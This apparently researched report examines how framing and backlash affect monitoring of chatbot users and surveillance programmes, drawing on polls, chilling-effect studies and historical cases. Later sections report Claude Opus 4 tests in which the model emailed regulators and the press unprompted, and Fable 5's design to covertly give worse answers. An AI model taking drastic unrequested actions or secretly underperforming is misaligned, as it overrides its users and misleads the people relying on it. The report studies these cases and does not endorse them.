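The contrast comes partly from the news itself, because Gizmodo was writing mainly about fraud, hacking and political influence campaigns. Some of the accounts OpenAI had caught were linked to the Chinese government and had asked for help proposing large systems to monitor social media. Readers of that article therefore saw surveillance described as something OpenAI was preventing.

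OpenAI had not published how many reports it made to police, so neither site could tell readers how rare they were. A Futurism reader could easily have imagined thousands.

### Contractors, bosses and the police

Journalists also use the same words for practices that have little to do with catching misuse. Cox (2026), in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, reported for the technology site 404 Media that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations. The contractors rate and criticise the chatbot's replies so that OpenAI can improve them.

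The contractors do not see usernames, but they can see a summary of what ChatGPT remembers about the user, which sometimes suggests where the person lives (Constantin, 2026, *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations*). OpenAI first filters out personal details but acknowledges that the filter misses some. When 404 Media asked where OpenAI told users that people might read their chats, the company did not answer until after the article came out, when it pointed to a help page.

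Project Lily contractors read conversations to judge the chatbot, while OpenAI's misuse reviewers open a conversation because software has flagged it. The contractors may well read more innocent people's chats, but the misuse reviewers can do far more to any one person. The two jobs overlap in purpose, since Cox saw documents in which contractors were training ChatGPT to flatter users less, and several lawsuits blame that flattery for suicides.

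The headlines did little to distinguish the two kinds of reading. Cox's was about "The Humans Reading Your ChatGPT Chats". Tom's Guide's *OpenAI paid contractors to read ChatGPT conversations* added advice on "how to protect yourself". But Ferreira (2026) included the purpose in the headline *ChatGPT transcripts are reportedly read by humans to improve responses*. A reader who remembered the police story and saw only the other headlines could have assumed that these were the same reviewers.

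Such stories predate chatbots. Fortune (2025) recalled a 2019 report that Facebook had paid contractors to transcribe users' audio chats without telling the contractors how it had obtained the recordings. Each such scandal probably makes it harder for the next company to defend its safety review, even if the review is unrelated.

The legal scholar Daniel Solove's taxonomy of privacy harms provides more precise terms. Gumusel, Zhou and Sanfilippo (2024) applied it to chatbots in *User Privacy Harms and Risks in Conversational AI*, after interviewing 13 users. They define surveillance as watching or recording that makes a person uncomfortable, disclosure as passing the person's data on, and exclusion as failing to tell people what happens to their data. A police referral raises the problem of disclosure. Project Lily is better described as exclusion, because OpenAI had done so little to make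 users aware of it. The definition of surveillance is awkward because a headline that makes people uneasy about a system could turn it into surveillance even if the system hasn't changed.

Anthropic's Smart Reports feature, which it sells to employers, may be the practice that best fits the ordinary meaning of surveillance. Claude reads a sample of a team's conversations from up to the previous 28 days and tells managers what the team used it for, what that cost and where the work got stuck. Wilkins (2026), in *Anthropic Debuts Tool for Your Boss to Spy on Your Claude Chats*, called the feature a "workplace AI-surveillance tool" in the article's description and doubted that it would keep workers anonymous.

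Anthropic built some limits into the feature. According to its *Get started with smart reports*, the feature is off by default and available only to large business customers. Managers cannot ask it about health, union activity, political views or workers' feelings about a named person. It counts conversations on those subjects in the totals but shows no summaries of them. Anthropic also tells employers not to use the reports to evaluate individuals.

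Wilkins left out these limits, but also the detail that most supports the headline. The reports replace names with "User", but a company can turn on a setting that lets managers reveal who held a conversation and logs each time they do. Even without that setting, a one-paragraph summary of someone's work will often identify them on a team of four. An employer has obvious power over its staff, and the purpose is to manage spending and work, so it would be hard to call this safety monitoring.

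Exploding Topics' *73% Fear Their AI Prompts Going Public* reports that only 22 per cent of people who used AI at work were uncomfortable with the prospect of employer oversight, so workers may be less hostile to monitoring than the title suggests. The survey comes from a marketing site, however, and "oversight" is a gentler word than "spying".

### Pew's sixteen descriptions

The best-known experiment on wording took place between 11 and 21 July 2013, six weeks after the Snowden leaks. The Pew Research Center telephoned 2,002 American adults and asked whether they would favour or oppose a government data-collection programme, which it described differently to different people.

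The questionnaire in Pew Research Center's *July 11-14 and 18-21, 2013 Omnibus surveys* (2013) used sixteen descriptions of government data collection, which varied in three ways. In each, the government was collecting one of four kinds of data: records of phone calls (such as their dates and times), similar records of emails, the calls themselves, or the emails themselves. Some people heard that it did so "with court approval", and some heard that it was part of anti-terrorism efforts.

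Support for the programme was 37 per cent among people who were told about court approval and 25 per cent among those who were not. It was 35 per cent when Pew mentioned terrorism and 26 per cent when it did not. With about a thousand people in each group, chance would seldom produce a gap of more than four points. More people opposed the programme than favoured it under every description.

The different wordings in Pew's experiment gave people different information, although the results are usually called wording effects. A programme that needs a court's approval is different from one that does not, so it was sensible for people to prefer it. Slate's *How to Get More People to Approve of the NSA's Data Snooping* (2013) joked that the trick was to "Just Add 'Terrorism'!", but mentioning a court raised approval slightly more. The experiment cannot show the effect of the word "surveillance",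 because Pew opened every version by mentioning the government's "surveillance programs".

Ordinary polls from that summer differed by more. iMediaEthics' *Why 3 Polls on NSA Snooping Produce Wildly Contradictory Results* compared three on the NSA's phone records programme. Supporters led by 15 points in a poll by Pew and the Washington Post, while opponents led by 16 in Gallup's and by 20 in CBS's. Support was 56 per cent in the Pew poll and 38 per cent in the CBS poll, a gap of 18 points. The site called the difference between the two a 35-point swing, which overstates how many people would have answered differently, because the margin moves by two points for every 1 per cent of respondents who change sides.

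Pew and the Post told people about court orders and terrorism, while CBS asked about the phone records of "ordinary Americans". The polls also reached different people on different days. So the emotional force of any one word can explain only part of the 18-point difference.

The scale of data collection may also affect approval. Business Insider's *Public Support For The Government's Surveillance Programs Depends On How You Word* (2013) reported that 50 per cent of Americans approved of collecting phone and internet data to fight terrorism when Pew asked a standard question. In the experiment, only 35 per cent approved of collection for the same purpose. Participants had been told that the government was collecting data from "nearly all" calls or emails in the country, which could explain the difference.

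### Which crimes justify scanning?

Lisa Geierhaas and colleagues (2023) tested the effect of purpose more directly, and on a technology that companies had proposed. They asked a representative sample of Germans about client-side scanning for child abuse images, terrorism, drug trafficking, drug use and tax evasion. Most accepted scanning for the gravest crimes, such as child abuse and terrorism, but support was significantly lower for other offences.

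Even among supporters, only about 20 per cent were unconcerned about potential abuse of the system. Both sides in the argument over Apple's scanner could therefore claim these people, who would have allowed a search for child abuse images but shared the critics' fear of what might follow. If the search were extended to tax evasion, many of them would presumably withdraw their support, but the scanner would already be on their phones.

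Tran and colleagues got a different result for chatbots. They showed 300 American ChatGPT users 30 short scenarios each, in which somebody received the user's conversations. They randomly varied the recipient, the country, the purpose, the type of conversation, whether the user had been told or asked, and whether names and other personal details had been removed. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how appropriate each use was and how much it would concern them.

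The average appropriateness rating was low, at 37.6. Ratings were about four points lower when nobody had told the user about the collection than when the user had been asked in advance. Leaving in personal details lowered ratings by another two points. Neither the recipient (a hospital, an insurer or a government agency) nor the purpose (advertising or fighting terrorism) made a detectable difference.

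The study is precise enough to rule out a large effect in its scenarios. Based on the published estimate and its standard error, a purpose of fighting terrorism changed the rating by between minus 3.6 and plus 0.8 points, compared with improving the user's experience. But it is hard to believe that people care so little about who reads their chats and why. Each participant read 30 paragraphs that differed in seven details, and someone skimming the twentieth could easily miss one. Even the effects the researchers detected were small.

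The German participants, by contrast, were considering named crimes, so the difference between child abuse and tax evasion was hard to overlook. None of the chatbot scenarios described a company reading a conversation because the user seemed about to kill someone, so the study provides little evidence about public reactions to OpenAI's police referrals.

### Canadians after Tumbler Ridge

One large survey did cover such referrals. In *Banning children under 16 from social media platforms widely supported by parents* (2026), the Angus Reid Institute asked 4,005 Canadian adults whether the law should require companies like OpenAI to tell the authorities when someone uses a chatbot to discuss illegal or potentially illegal topics. The survey ran from 11 to 17 March 2026, a month after the shooting.

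Thirty-two per cent of Canadians surveyed said companies should report users even if the activity was only potentially illegal. Another 45 per cent said companies should report users only if the activity was illegal, and 9 per cent said they should not report them. The institute summarised this as three-quarters of Canadians wanting companies to report users who break the law.

That is a weaker mandate than it sounds, because discussing a crime is often legal, and describing scenes of gun violence to a chatbot, as the Tumbler Ridge shooter did, may well be legal too. A company that took the 45 per cent's answer literally might not have had to report her. Many of those respondents probably meant that companies should report real danger but not harmless talk, which was not one of the options.

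Older people were much more likely to want potentially illegal activity reported. Among under-35s, 17 per cent of men and 25 per cent of women wanted this, compared with 43 per cent of men and 46 per cent of women aged 55 or over. Younger people are more likely to use chatbots, so they may be thinking of their own conversations, while older people may be thinking of other people's.

No pollster seems to have asked the same question before the shooting, so nobody can say how much the shooting changed opinion. A survey published that February by the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy (2026) gives some background, with 79 per cent of Canadians concerned about chatbots violating privacy and 73 per cent about harmful behaviours. Most people must have had both concerns, and a news story could draw their attention to either one.

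Surveys of self-selected groups show the same mixed views. Most readers who answered a questionnaire from The Logic, a Canadian business publication, wanted companies to be required to report concerning conversations to the authorities, though one was "uneasy" about letting companies decide what counts as an imminent threat. The digital-rights group OpenMedia, whose supporters were likely to favor privacy already, received more than 2,500 responses to a survey in 2026 and reported that respondents wanted both action on real harms and stronger privacy.

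### Did people stop reading and searching?

Opinions about monitoring are easy to express, so researchers have also looked for chilling effects in people's behavior. Jonathon Penney (2016), a legal scholar, studied visits to 48 Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects, such as al-Qaeda and car bombs. He chose the subjects from keywords that the Department of Homeland Security used to monitor social media.

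Penney compared monthly visits before and after June 2013 over 32 months. He used an interrupted time series, which projects the earlier trend forward and tests whether later figures depart from it. Visits dropped suddenly by roughly 20 to 30 per cent, depending on the calculation, and the trend changed from rising to falling. Comparison groups of other articles did not show the same break.

Other explanations for the decline are possible. The Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013 drew people to articles about terrorism just before the leaks, so interest was likely to fall afterwards anyway. Wars also cause spikes in interest, which is why Penney had to exclude the article on Hamas. The visitor counts left out people using the mobile site at a time when many were switching to phones. That switch would explain a gradual decline better than a sudden one, and it should have affected the comparison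 articles too. The Boston bombing is the more serious problem because it mainly affected the articles he was studying.

In the first version of their study of Google searches, Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker followed 282 search terms in the United States and ten other countries. They had people rate how likely each term was to get the searcher into trouble with the US government or cause personal embarrassment. After the leaks, searches for the terms with the highest government-trouble ratings fell by about 2 per cent relative to the level predicted from the other terms. A later version, covering 41 countries, found the largest falls for terms that were sensitive in both ways.

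The Google study's comparison with ordinary search terms makes it unlikely that a general change in Google use explains the 2 per cent fall, but the fall is small enough that other news could have contributed. The study also relies on Google Trends, which measures a term's relative popularity rather than the number of people searching. Neither study can show why any particular person stayed away, or whether the lost visits were for serious research or idle curiosity.

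The privacy researcher Sören Preibusch (2015) found that the leaks produced only a brief rise in interest in privacy and little lasting change in how people protected themselves online. This is compatible with a chilling effect, because skipping an article about car bombs is easier than learning to use new software.

The NSA had been collecting data for years before June 2013, but people could react only once they had read about it. If the same is true of chatbots, users will be no more cautious with a company that secretly monitors them heavily than with one that does not monitor them at all. Disclosure may therefore cause some of the harm that critics attribute to monitoring, although people who don't know about monitoring cannot protect themselves from it.

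Nobody seems to have published a similar before-and-after study of chatbot conversations. OpenAI could compare what people asked about violence, drugs or mental illness before and after the August 2025 disclosure, but outsiders do not have the data. For now the only evidence is what people report. In YouGov's *Privacy and Government Surveillance* (2026), a June survey of 1,003 American citizens, 25 per cent said they had held back a post or message because they were concerned the government might be monitoring it. Forty-six per cent thought surveillance made people less likely to express political views online. People often believe that others are more affected than they are, and they may misremember why they decided not to post something.

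### Worried users who stay

Chatbots have become more popular while distrust of them has remained high. In a Pew survey of 5,119 American adults in February 2026, 71 per cent said AI would make their personal data less secure (The Next Web, 2026). Forty-nine per cent used chatbots, up from about a third in 2024. One in ten used them for emotional support (Pew Research Center, 2026).

Enock and Margetts (2026), in *Large Language Models in the UK*, found a similar combination among 2,002 British adults in December 2025. Seventy per cent were worried about the risks of chatbots and 77 per cent were enthusiastic about the benefits. Nearly a third of those who used chatbots at least weekly did so for personal and emotional support. The respondents came from an online research panel and 93 per cent had tried a chatbot, compared with 58 per cent in a 2026 Ipsos survey for the BBC, so they were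 probably more comfortable with technology than the country as a whole.

Tran and colleagues found the contradiction within a single group of users. Eighty-two per cent rated chatbot conversations as sensitive or highly sensitive, and on average they doubted that their chats would stay private. But 47 per cent had discussed their health with ChatGPT, and about a quarter had used it for mental-health support.

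Many users don't know what they are accepting, so economists go too far when they infer from such behaviour that people don't really care about privacy. 9to5Mac reported that in a DuckDuckGo survey of nearly 2,000 American adults, only 25 per cent knew that law enforcement can subpoena AI chats. Fifty-eight per cent were uncomfortable with companies using their conversations for training. DuckDuckGo markets itself on privacy and benefits from such results, but the ignorance it found is plausible. Other users may know the risks but have no better choice, since most large chatbot companies monitor for misuse.

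People can also keep using AI but tell it less. In the Exploding Topics survey, about 66 per cent of people said privacy concerns would not make them use AI less, though they might be more careful. If that is typical, an alarming headline would change which subjects people avoid, not the number of accounts. ChatGPT's growth after August 2025 therefore shows that the backlash did not cause a mass departure, but it doesn't rule out a chilling effect. Similarly, a 30 per cent fall in visits to 48 Wikipedia articles would not have been noticeable in the site's total traffic.

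A company loses little money when users complain but stay, and its accounts don't record a loss when a depressed teenager stops confiding in a chatbot or a lawyer stops asking it about a client's crime.

### Who is watched

Answers in these surveys vary most with who is being monitored. In YouGov's poll, 75 per cent of Americans found it acceptable for the government to monitor the online activity of "suspected terrorists", but only 24 per cent said the same of "U.S. citizens". That 51-point gap is more than four times the effect of court approval in Pew's experiment. Suspicion mattered just as much for private social media messages. Six per cent thought the government could always monitor a citizen's messages, and another 55 per cent would allow it only if the person was under investigation for a crime.

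YouGov did not randomly assign these descriptions to different people, so the comparison with Pew is rough. It also asked about government, which can imprison people, and the gap might be narrower for a company. But the gap is far too large for tone to explain. Safeguards also appeared to matter in Pew's study and, less clearly, in the one on chatbots. Purpose mattered a great deal to the Germans and somewhat in Pew's experiment, but had no detectable effect on ChatGPT users. The evidence that the recipient matters is weakest among ordinary users, although Anthropic's business customers cared enough about it to delay buying. The word "surveillance" on its own probably has a smaller effect than telling people whether they are under suspicion.

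## Does bad publicity make developers weaken or hide their monitoring?

A company may fear bad headlines even if calling its monitoring "surveillance" changes few minds. Bad publicity has clearly ended some monitoring systems, mostly new ones that few people depended on. The evidence that it leads organisations to hide their monitoring comes mainly from two American government programmes of the early 2000s. The public record contains no clear case of a company doing this, but a well-hidden system would not appear there.

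### What each choice costs the company

The claim is that backlash discourages open monitoring, so companies either do less of it or say less about it. A simple model of when that should happen assumes a company that cares only about its own interests and has three options.

- *Open monitoring.* The company tells users what it checks and pays B, the cost of the backlash.
- *Hidden monitoring.* The company pays only if somebody finds out. Its expected cost is e × L, where e is the chance of exposure and L is the loss if that happens. L will usually be larger than B, because people will be angry about the secrecy as well as the monitoring.
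- *No monitoring.* The expected cost is d × H, where d is the chance that somebody traces a missed harm to the company, and H is what the company then pays in lawsuits, lost customers and new regulation.

The figures below are invented. They are in millions of dollars, with B at 20, L at 100 and H at 500.

| Situation | Open (B) | Hidden (e × L) | None (d × H) | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No recent disaster | 20 | 10% × 100 = 10 | 1% × 500 = 5 | None |
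| After a publicised disaster | 20 | 10% × 100 = 10 | 10% × 500 = 50 | Hidden |
| After a disaster, with outsiders investigating | 20 | 30% × 100 = 30 | 10% × 500 = 50 | Open |

With these figures, a developer loses less on average by hiding its monitoring than by being open about it if the chance of exposure is below 20 per cent (B divided by L), and loses less than with openness by not monitoring at all if d is below 4 per cent (B divided by H).

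A publicised disaster raises d, because reporters and lawyers start looking for a company's part in the next one. In the second row, monitoring nothing becomes too risky, but monitoring in secret is still cheaper than monitoring openly. Open monitoring is the cheapest choice only in the third row, where secret monitoring is also more likely to be exposed. If a campaign against surveillance then doubles the cost of openness to 40, secret monitoring, at 30, becomes the cheapest again. So bad publicity about monitoring should lead to secrecy where secrets are easy to keep, and to less monitoring where harms are hard to trace. OpenAI after the Tumbler Ridge shooting looks like the third row, since it made more police referrals and published a count of them.

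The model assumes that monitoring catches everything. If it prevented only 70 per cent of harms, the company would still bear 30 per cent of the 50 million, or 15 million, whether it monitored openly or secretly. In the third row, open monitoring would then cost 35 million, hidden monitoring 45 million and no monitoring 50 million, so the ranking would not change. But plaintiffs can use a company's records of earlier warnings against it, as in the Tumbler Ridge suits. If those records made the remaining harms three times as easy to trace, the 15 million would become 45 million. Open monitoring would then cost 65 million and hidden monitoring 75 million, so not monitoring, at 50 million, would cost the company least.

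Real companies also have motives other than cost. Some of the people who run these systems want to prevent deaths and would monitor at a loss.

### Samaritans Radar and Flock's microphones

Samaritans Radar is a useful test because it involved no advertisers, elections or paying customers. The Samaritans, a British charity that supports people in distress, launched it on 29 October 2014. The software searched tweets from the accounts each subscriber followed for phrases suggesting that the writer was struggling to cope. It emailed any such tweet to the subscriber, with advice on offering support. The Samaritans say on their website that they wanted to give people a second chance to see a worrying tweet from a friend.

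The app did not notify the people whose tweets it searched or ask for their consent. Some said it made people with mental-health problems feel more vulnerable, according to the BBC's *Samaritans pulls 'suicide watch' Radar app*. A bully could subscribe as easily as a friend and learn when a victim was at their lowest. People might also stop tweeting about their troubles and so lose the support they found on Twitter. Civil Society reported that more than 1,200 people signed a petition against the app.

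On 4 November the charity defended the app by arguing that data-protection law probably did not make it responsible for the tweets, and that if it did, an exemption for protecting someone's "vital interests" would probably apply. Three days later it suspended the app, and in March 2015 it closed it permanently. The law may have contributed, since the charity was in contact with the Information Commissioner, Britain's privacy regulator. But the charity suspended the app despite having a legal defence ready, and it put the users' objections first in its own explanation.

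Flock Safety, an American company best known for cameras that read number plates, took nine months to reach the same point. It also makes microphones that detect gunshots in the street, and in 2025 it began to pilot "distress detection", meant to pick up human voices in trouble. *Victory! Flock Ends Rollout Of Audio “Distress Detection” Of Human Voices* (Guariglia, 2026) gives the account of the EFF, which had campaigned against the feature. After the EFF criticised the product in October 2025, Flock changed the word "screaming" in its advertisement to "distress" without announcing it. In July 2026 Flock said it had removed the feature after "careful consideration and community consultation".

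The EFF feared that the microphones would bring armed police to loud arguments. It pointed out that after a gunshot detector raised an alarm in Chicago, police had shot at children who were lighting fireworks. Guariglia credits public pressure for Flock's decision, as one would expect from a campaigner, but he also argues that the feature would have broken eavesdropping laws in several states. Residents across the country were also fighting Flock's camera contracts, so the company had a larger business to protect by giving way on a pilot.

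Neither organisation gave up much, because Samaritans Radar had run for nine days and Flock was still trialling its feature. Flock kept its gunshot microphones, although the EFF objects to those as well.

### Carnivore and Total Information Awareness

From 1999 the FBI used software called Carnivore to intercept suspects' internet traffic under court orders. After an outcry over privacy, it renamed the software DCS1000 in 2001. An FBI spokesman admitted that Carnivore was "an unpopular name to begin with", according to Computerworld's *Carnivore gets a name change*. David Sobel of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, called the new name "a matter of public relations more than anything else". McLaughlin (2001), in *Name change doesn't impress Carnivore's critics*, reported that Sobel had seen no changes that answered the criticism.

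An independent review had recommended a new name, changes to the software and closer scrutiny of its use. The FBI said it would announce further changes later.

Within two years the FBI had stopped using Carnivore. EPIC's *Carnivore*, a collection of documents the group obtained, includes FBI reports to Congress showing that the bureau used commercial products instead, five times in fiscal 2002 and eight times in fiscal 2003. In Washington Technology's *FBI puts Carnivore out to pasture* (2005), the bureau said it had always expected to switch once companies sold suitable tools. This is believable, because thirteen uses in two years hardly justify maintaining its own software. The wiretaps continued under a court's supervision, as before, but campaigners no longer had a single tool with a frightening name to oppose.

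The Pentagon's Total Information Awareness programme is better evidence of concealment. Its researchers wanted to find terrorists by searching credit-card, medical, travel and police records. IEEE Spectrum's *TIA Is Dead--Long Live TIA* described its "Orwellian name and mission". Its head, the retired admiral John Poindexter, was also divisive. The Pentagon changed "Total" to "Terrorism" in the programme's name, but in September 2003 Congress removed its funding and directed that its parent office "be terminated immediately", as Secrecy News' *TIA TERMINATED, BUT NIMD LIVES ON* (2003) reported.

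Parts of the programme survived. Five months later, *Pentagon's terrorism research lives on at other agencies* (Sniffen, 2004) found that some projects had moved to intelligence offices. *TIA Lives On* (Harris, 2006) reported that Congress had stopped the programme "in name only". According to PR Watch's summary, *TIA's Different Names, Same Spy Games*, two key projects had gone to a research office at the NSA, where a $19 million contract to build the prototype was renamed "Basketball".

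Congress had openly allowed several related projects to continue, including one meant to give early warning of disease outbreaks, so the agencies were not simply defying it. According to press reports discussed in Schneier's *NSA Warrantless Wiretapping and Total Information Awareness*, lawmakers had also written a classified annex that preserved funding for the programme's components if other agencies took them over. The annex limited these tools to military and foreign-intelligence purposes. The protesters therefore won a real restriction but lost the means to check whether anyone observed it. EFF (2003) had warned of this within days of the vote, predicting that the work would have "little, if any, public accountability".

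Both programmes fit the model's prediction about secrecy. An intelligence agency can reduce the risk of exposure by classifying a budget, and it has no customers to lose. It is harder for a company to keep secrets, because its engineers leave for competitors, researchers probe its products, and people who sue it can demand its documents.

### Hidden limits in Claude Fable 5

Anthropic came close to hidden monitoring in June 2026, and bad publicity forced the company to be open about it. Fable 5's classifiers screened for requests about hacking, biology and the development of advanced AI. If a request concerned hacking or biology, the user saw a notice and got an answer from a weaker model. If it concerned advanced AI development, Fable 5 was designed to give a worse answer without telling the user. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about three requests in 10,000.

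Anthropic disclosed the practice in one paragraph of the model's 319-page system card, the safety document that accompanies a release. AI researchers found the paragraph within hours. The journalist Sharon Goldman (2026) reports in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that the critics included former employees, safety experts who normally sided with the company, and Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who called the policy "secret sabotage". The day after the launch, Anthropic apologised and promised to make the limits visible.

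*Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) quotes Anthropic's technical reason for having hidden the safeguards. Anthropic said that a visible safeguard takes longer to build well because users can test it until they find a way round it, while a hidden one can be narrower and catch fewer innocent requests. This is a reasonable security argument, and a company mainly worried about embarrassment would have left the paragraph out of the system card. But Anthropic's reasoning covered only how well the filter worked, and not the risk that a user who gets a deliberately poor answer may build something on it.

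The critics also suspected Anthropic's motives. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast.ai, objected that Anthropic could still use its best model to develop better ones while denying others that help. He proposed in Fortune (2026) that the company with the leading model should instead bar itself from such work and let everyone else do it.

Anthropic kept the restriction and changed only how visible it was. Willison would have preferred Anthropic to drop the whole category. Anthropic warned that the change might also mean more false alarms for users while it adjusted the classifiers.

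### The Claude Opus 4 whistleblowing tests

The reaction to Fable 5 was about something Anthropic had done to its customers. A year earlier, the company had drawn almost as much criticism for reporting a test result.

In May 2025, Anthropic published a 120-page system card for Claude Opus 4. In one test, the model worked as an assistant at a fictional drug company and found plans to hide deaths and injuries in a clinical trial. It emailed the regulators and copied in a news organisation before the simulated user could intervene. Its instructions told it to "act boldly in service of your values" and to follow its conscience even against normal procedures. Anthropic wrote that the model often acted this way when it had command-line access, clear evidence of serious wrongdoing and similar instructions.

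The behaviour wasn't new. In 58 of 414 simulated conversations (14 per cent), a classifier found that Opus 4 took a surprising and drastic action that nobody had directly requested. The rates for three other Claude models were 9 to 11 per cent. Since the researchers had designed many of these conversations to provoke bad behaviour, the percentages don't measure how often it happens in ordinary use.

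Sam Bowman, an Anthropic researcher, posted that if the model thought someone was doing something "egregiously immoral", it would contact the press and regulators or lock the person out of their systems. He didn't mention that the model had been given special instructions and unusual access. VentureBeat collected the replies. One developer asked "What kind of surveillance state world are we trying to build here?", another said he would never give the model access to his computer, and a third said the post made him root for OpenAI. VentureBeat called the behaviour a "ratting" mode and at first described it as a feature, but later corrected that description. Bowman deleted the post, saying that people were taking it out of context.

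Some of the concern was justified. Anthropic itself warned that the model could act wrongly on incomplete information, and a company that gives an AI agent its email password needs to know that. The comparison with OpenAI was much less fair. Dubach notes in *Your AI Assistant Might Rat You Out* that the programmer Simon Willison later gave various companies' models evidence of fraud and an email tool, and concluded that "they pretty much all will" report it. Anthropic took the blame for a common behaviour because it had looked for it and published what it found.

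Goldman (2025), in *When an AI model misbehaves, the public deserves to know*, thought such a reaction would likely make other companies less open. She noted that Google had published the card for Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks late, and that OpenAI had released GPT-4.1 without one. But those lapses happened in March and April, before the reaction to Opus 4, so it cannot have caused them. They show that companies already had reasons to publish less. In May, however, OpenAI opened a website with results from its safety tests, a step toward more openness.

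Anthropic did not stop disclosing embarrassing facts either, as the Fable 5 card shows. The card's length is poor evidence of candour, since critics complained that the important paragraph was hard to find, but a company that had learned to hide such facts would not have printed that paragraph at all. Anthropic was punished for its candour, but there is little sign so far that this has made it less candid.

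### Removing the knowledge instead of watching the user

A developer can also avoid the accusation of spying by making a model less able to help with misuse. In October 2026, the Chinese AI company Moonshot reduced the ability of its Kimi K3.1 Pro model to carry out cyberattacks as fears of AI-powered hacking grew, according to *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (Baptista, 2026). Moonshot removed cybersecurity material from the text the model learned from and from the exercises used in its later training.

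The model scored 81 per cent on the company's own hacking test, against 90.5 per cent for a version without these measures, according to InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026). The failure rate therefore doubled, from 9.5 to 19 per cent. But an attacker would still succeed about four times in five, and the filtered model was still better at hacking than its predecessor.

Moonshot says it cut Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking skills, and fear of a privacy backlash probably had nothing to do with that decision. The company was about to publish the model's weights, the numbers that let anyone run it on their own computers, and a company cannot monitor a model running on somebody else's machine. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, notes that Moonshot made the cuts before releasing the weights, while it still had control. Regulation may also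 have been a motive, because a week earlier China had proposed banning the export of AI technology that generates malicious software and restricting tools that find security flaws automatically.

This approach is attractive for companies that do run their own models, because nobody reads conversations, hackers have no archive to steal, and no innocent user gets a visit from the police. But it can replace only part of what monitoring does. A man planning to shoot his former manager needs little technical knowledge from a chatbot, and no change to the training data would reveal that a thief is using a bank's access key. The approach also hurts defenders. Moonshot argues that open models help organisations test their own software for weaknesses, and a model that is worse at breaking into systems is also worse at this testing.

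OpenAI's October limits on what ChatGPT tells people about past mass attacks follow similar reasoning, but the company also kept its police referrals.

### Anthropic's pause on new releases

Anthropic's announcement of 30 November 2026 suggests that reputation does not push developers steadily towards weaker safeguards. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), by the company's chief executive, disclosed that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved. CNN's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) described the aim as making sure that safety and security keep up with development.

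Users had complained since June that the filters blocked harmless work. Anthropic delayed its next model, which costs money and gives competitors time, when it could have pleased these users by loosening the filters and releasing the model on schedule. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the essay also describes giving outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, which a company trying to hide its practices would be unlikely to do.

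The pause is only indirect evidence about backlash, because nobody was demanding that Anthropic stop monitoring these unreleased models. Better filters might also mean filters that block fewer innocent people, which is what the complaining users wanted. Lotz points out that the essay appeared less than two weeks after Anthropic's stock-market debut, when a disaster would have been particularly expensive, which corresponds to a larger H in the model.

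Amodei gives a reason to think reputation can improve safety. When recruits tell him they chose Anthropic for some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He reports that after a few of these conversations, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice, and that customers and the media sometimes have the same effect. He gives no figures, and the account makes his company look good. He calls commercial pressure in the other direction "very real".

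This may not work for monitoring, since few engineers are likely to choose an employer because its staff read more private conversations. Still, employees at OpenAI complained internally that the company was reporting too few dangerous users, so monitoring too little can also lose a developer the goodwill of its staff.

### The cases compared

The table leaves out Moonshot's filtering and Anthropic's release pause, because neither was a response to complaints about monitoring.

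| Measure | Main objectors | Response | Rival explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| FBI's Carnivore, 1999 | Privacy groups | Renamed, later replaced | A review's advice; better commercial software |
| Total Information Awareness, 2003 | Privacy groups, Congress | Renamed and defunded; partly continued in secret | Congress chose to keep some of it |
| Samaritans Radar, 2014 | Twitter users, many with mental-health problems | Withdrawn | Data-protection law |
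| Apple's photo scan, 2021 | Security researchers, civil-liberties groups, customers | Postponed, then withdrawn | Encryption; flaws in the matching |
| EU plan for compulsory message scanning, 2022 | Campaigners, scientists, Signal | Governments dropped compulsion | Legal advice that it breached rights |
| Twitter's moderation, 2022 | Its new owner, conservatives | Weakened | The owner's own views; financial losses |
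| Meta's moderation, 2025 | Republican politicians | Weakened | A high error rate |
| Claude Opus 4 test report, 2025 | Developers | One post deleted; reports continued | The post left out key conditions |
| OpenAI's police referrals, 2025 | Users, writers, lawyers | Kept, then greatly expanded | Deaths and lawsuits pushed the other way |
| Flock's distress detection, 2025 | EFF | Advertisement reworded; feature withdrawn | Eavesdropping laws; the fight over its cameras |
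| Anthropic's 30-day retention, 2026 | Business customers, developers | Redesigned; some customers exempt meanwhile | Lost sales; a competing offer from OpenAI |
| Fable 5's hidden limits, 2026 | AI researchers, policy experts | Kept but made visible | None obvious, since the reversal took a day |

Backlash seems to have stopped new measures much more easily than established ones. Apple never switched on its scanner, no EU authority ever issued a compulsory scanning order, Flock was running a pilot, and Samaritans Radar lasted nine days. OpenAI's referrals and the FBI's wiretaps, which were already part of how those organisations worked, continued. This makes sense because ending an established system causes a visible loss. When Facebook stopped scanning messages in Europe in 2020, child-protection groups had a figure to quote within months, whereas nobody can count the children Apple's scanner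 would have helped.

Twitter and Meta are the exceptions, since both weakened monitoring that had run for years, but neither was mainly answering ordinary users.

### What the record leaves out

The two clearest cases of monitoring that continued out of public view both involve government agencies. This may be because companies seldom hide their monitoring, or because government monitoring is easier to uncover. EPIC learned what had become of Carnivore through the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public a right to federal documents. No similar law covers an AI company's files, so outsiders depend on lawsuits, leaks, regulators with special powers, and whatever the company chooses to publish.

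Counting only the known cases could greatly understate how often companies hide their monitoring. Suppose that 20 companies face an outcry, and that ten cancel their monitoring and ten hide it. If outsiders discover one of the ten hidden systems, they will know of ten cancellations and one concealment. They would conclude that about 9 per cent of companies respond by hiding their monitoring, when the true share is half.

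Plans that a company abandons before announcing them are even harder to find. After 2021, an engineer at another phone maker who proposed scanning photos on the device would have had to explain why it would go better than it had for Apple. Companies probably dropped some proposals in internal meetings that no outsider attended.

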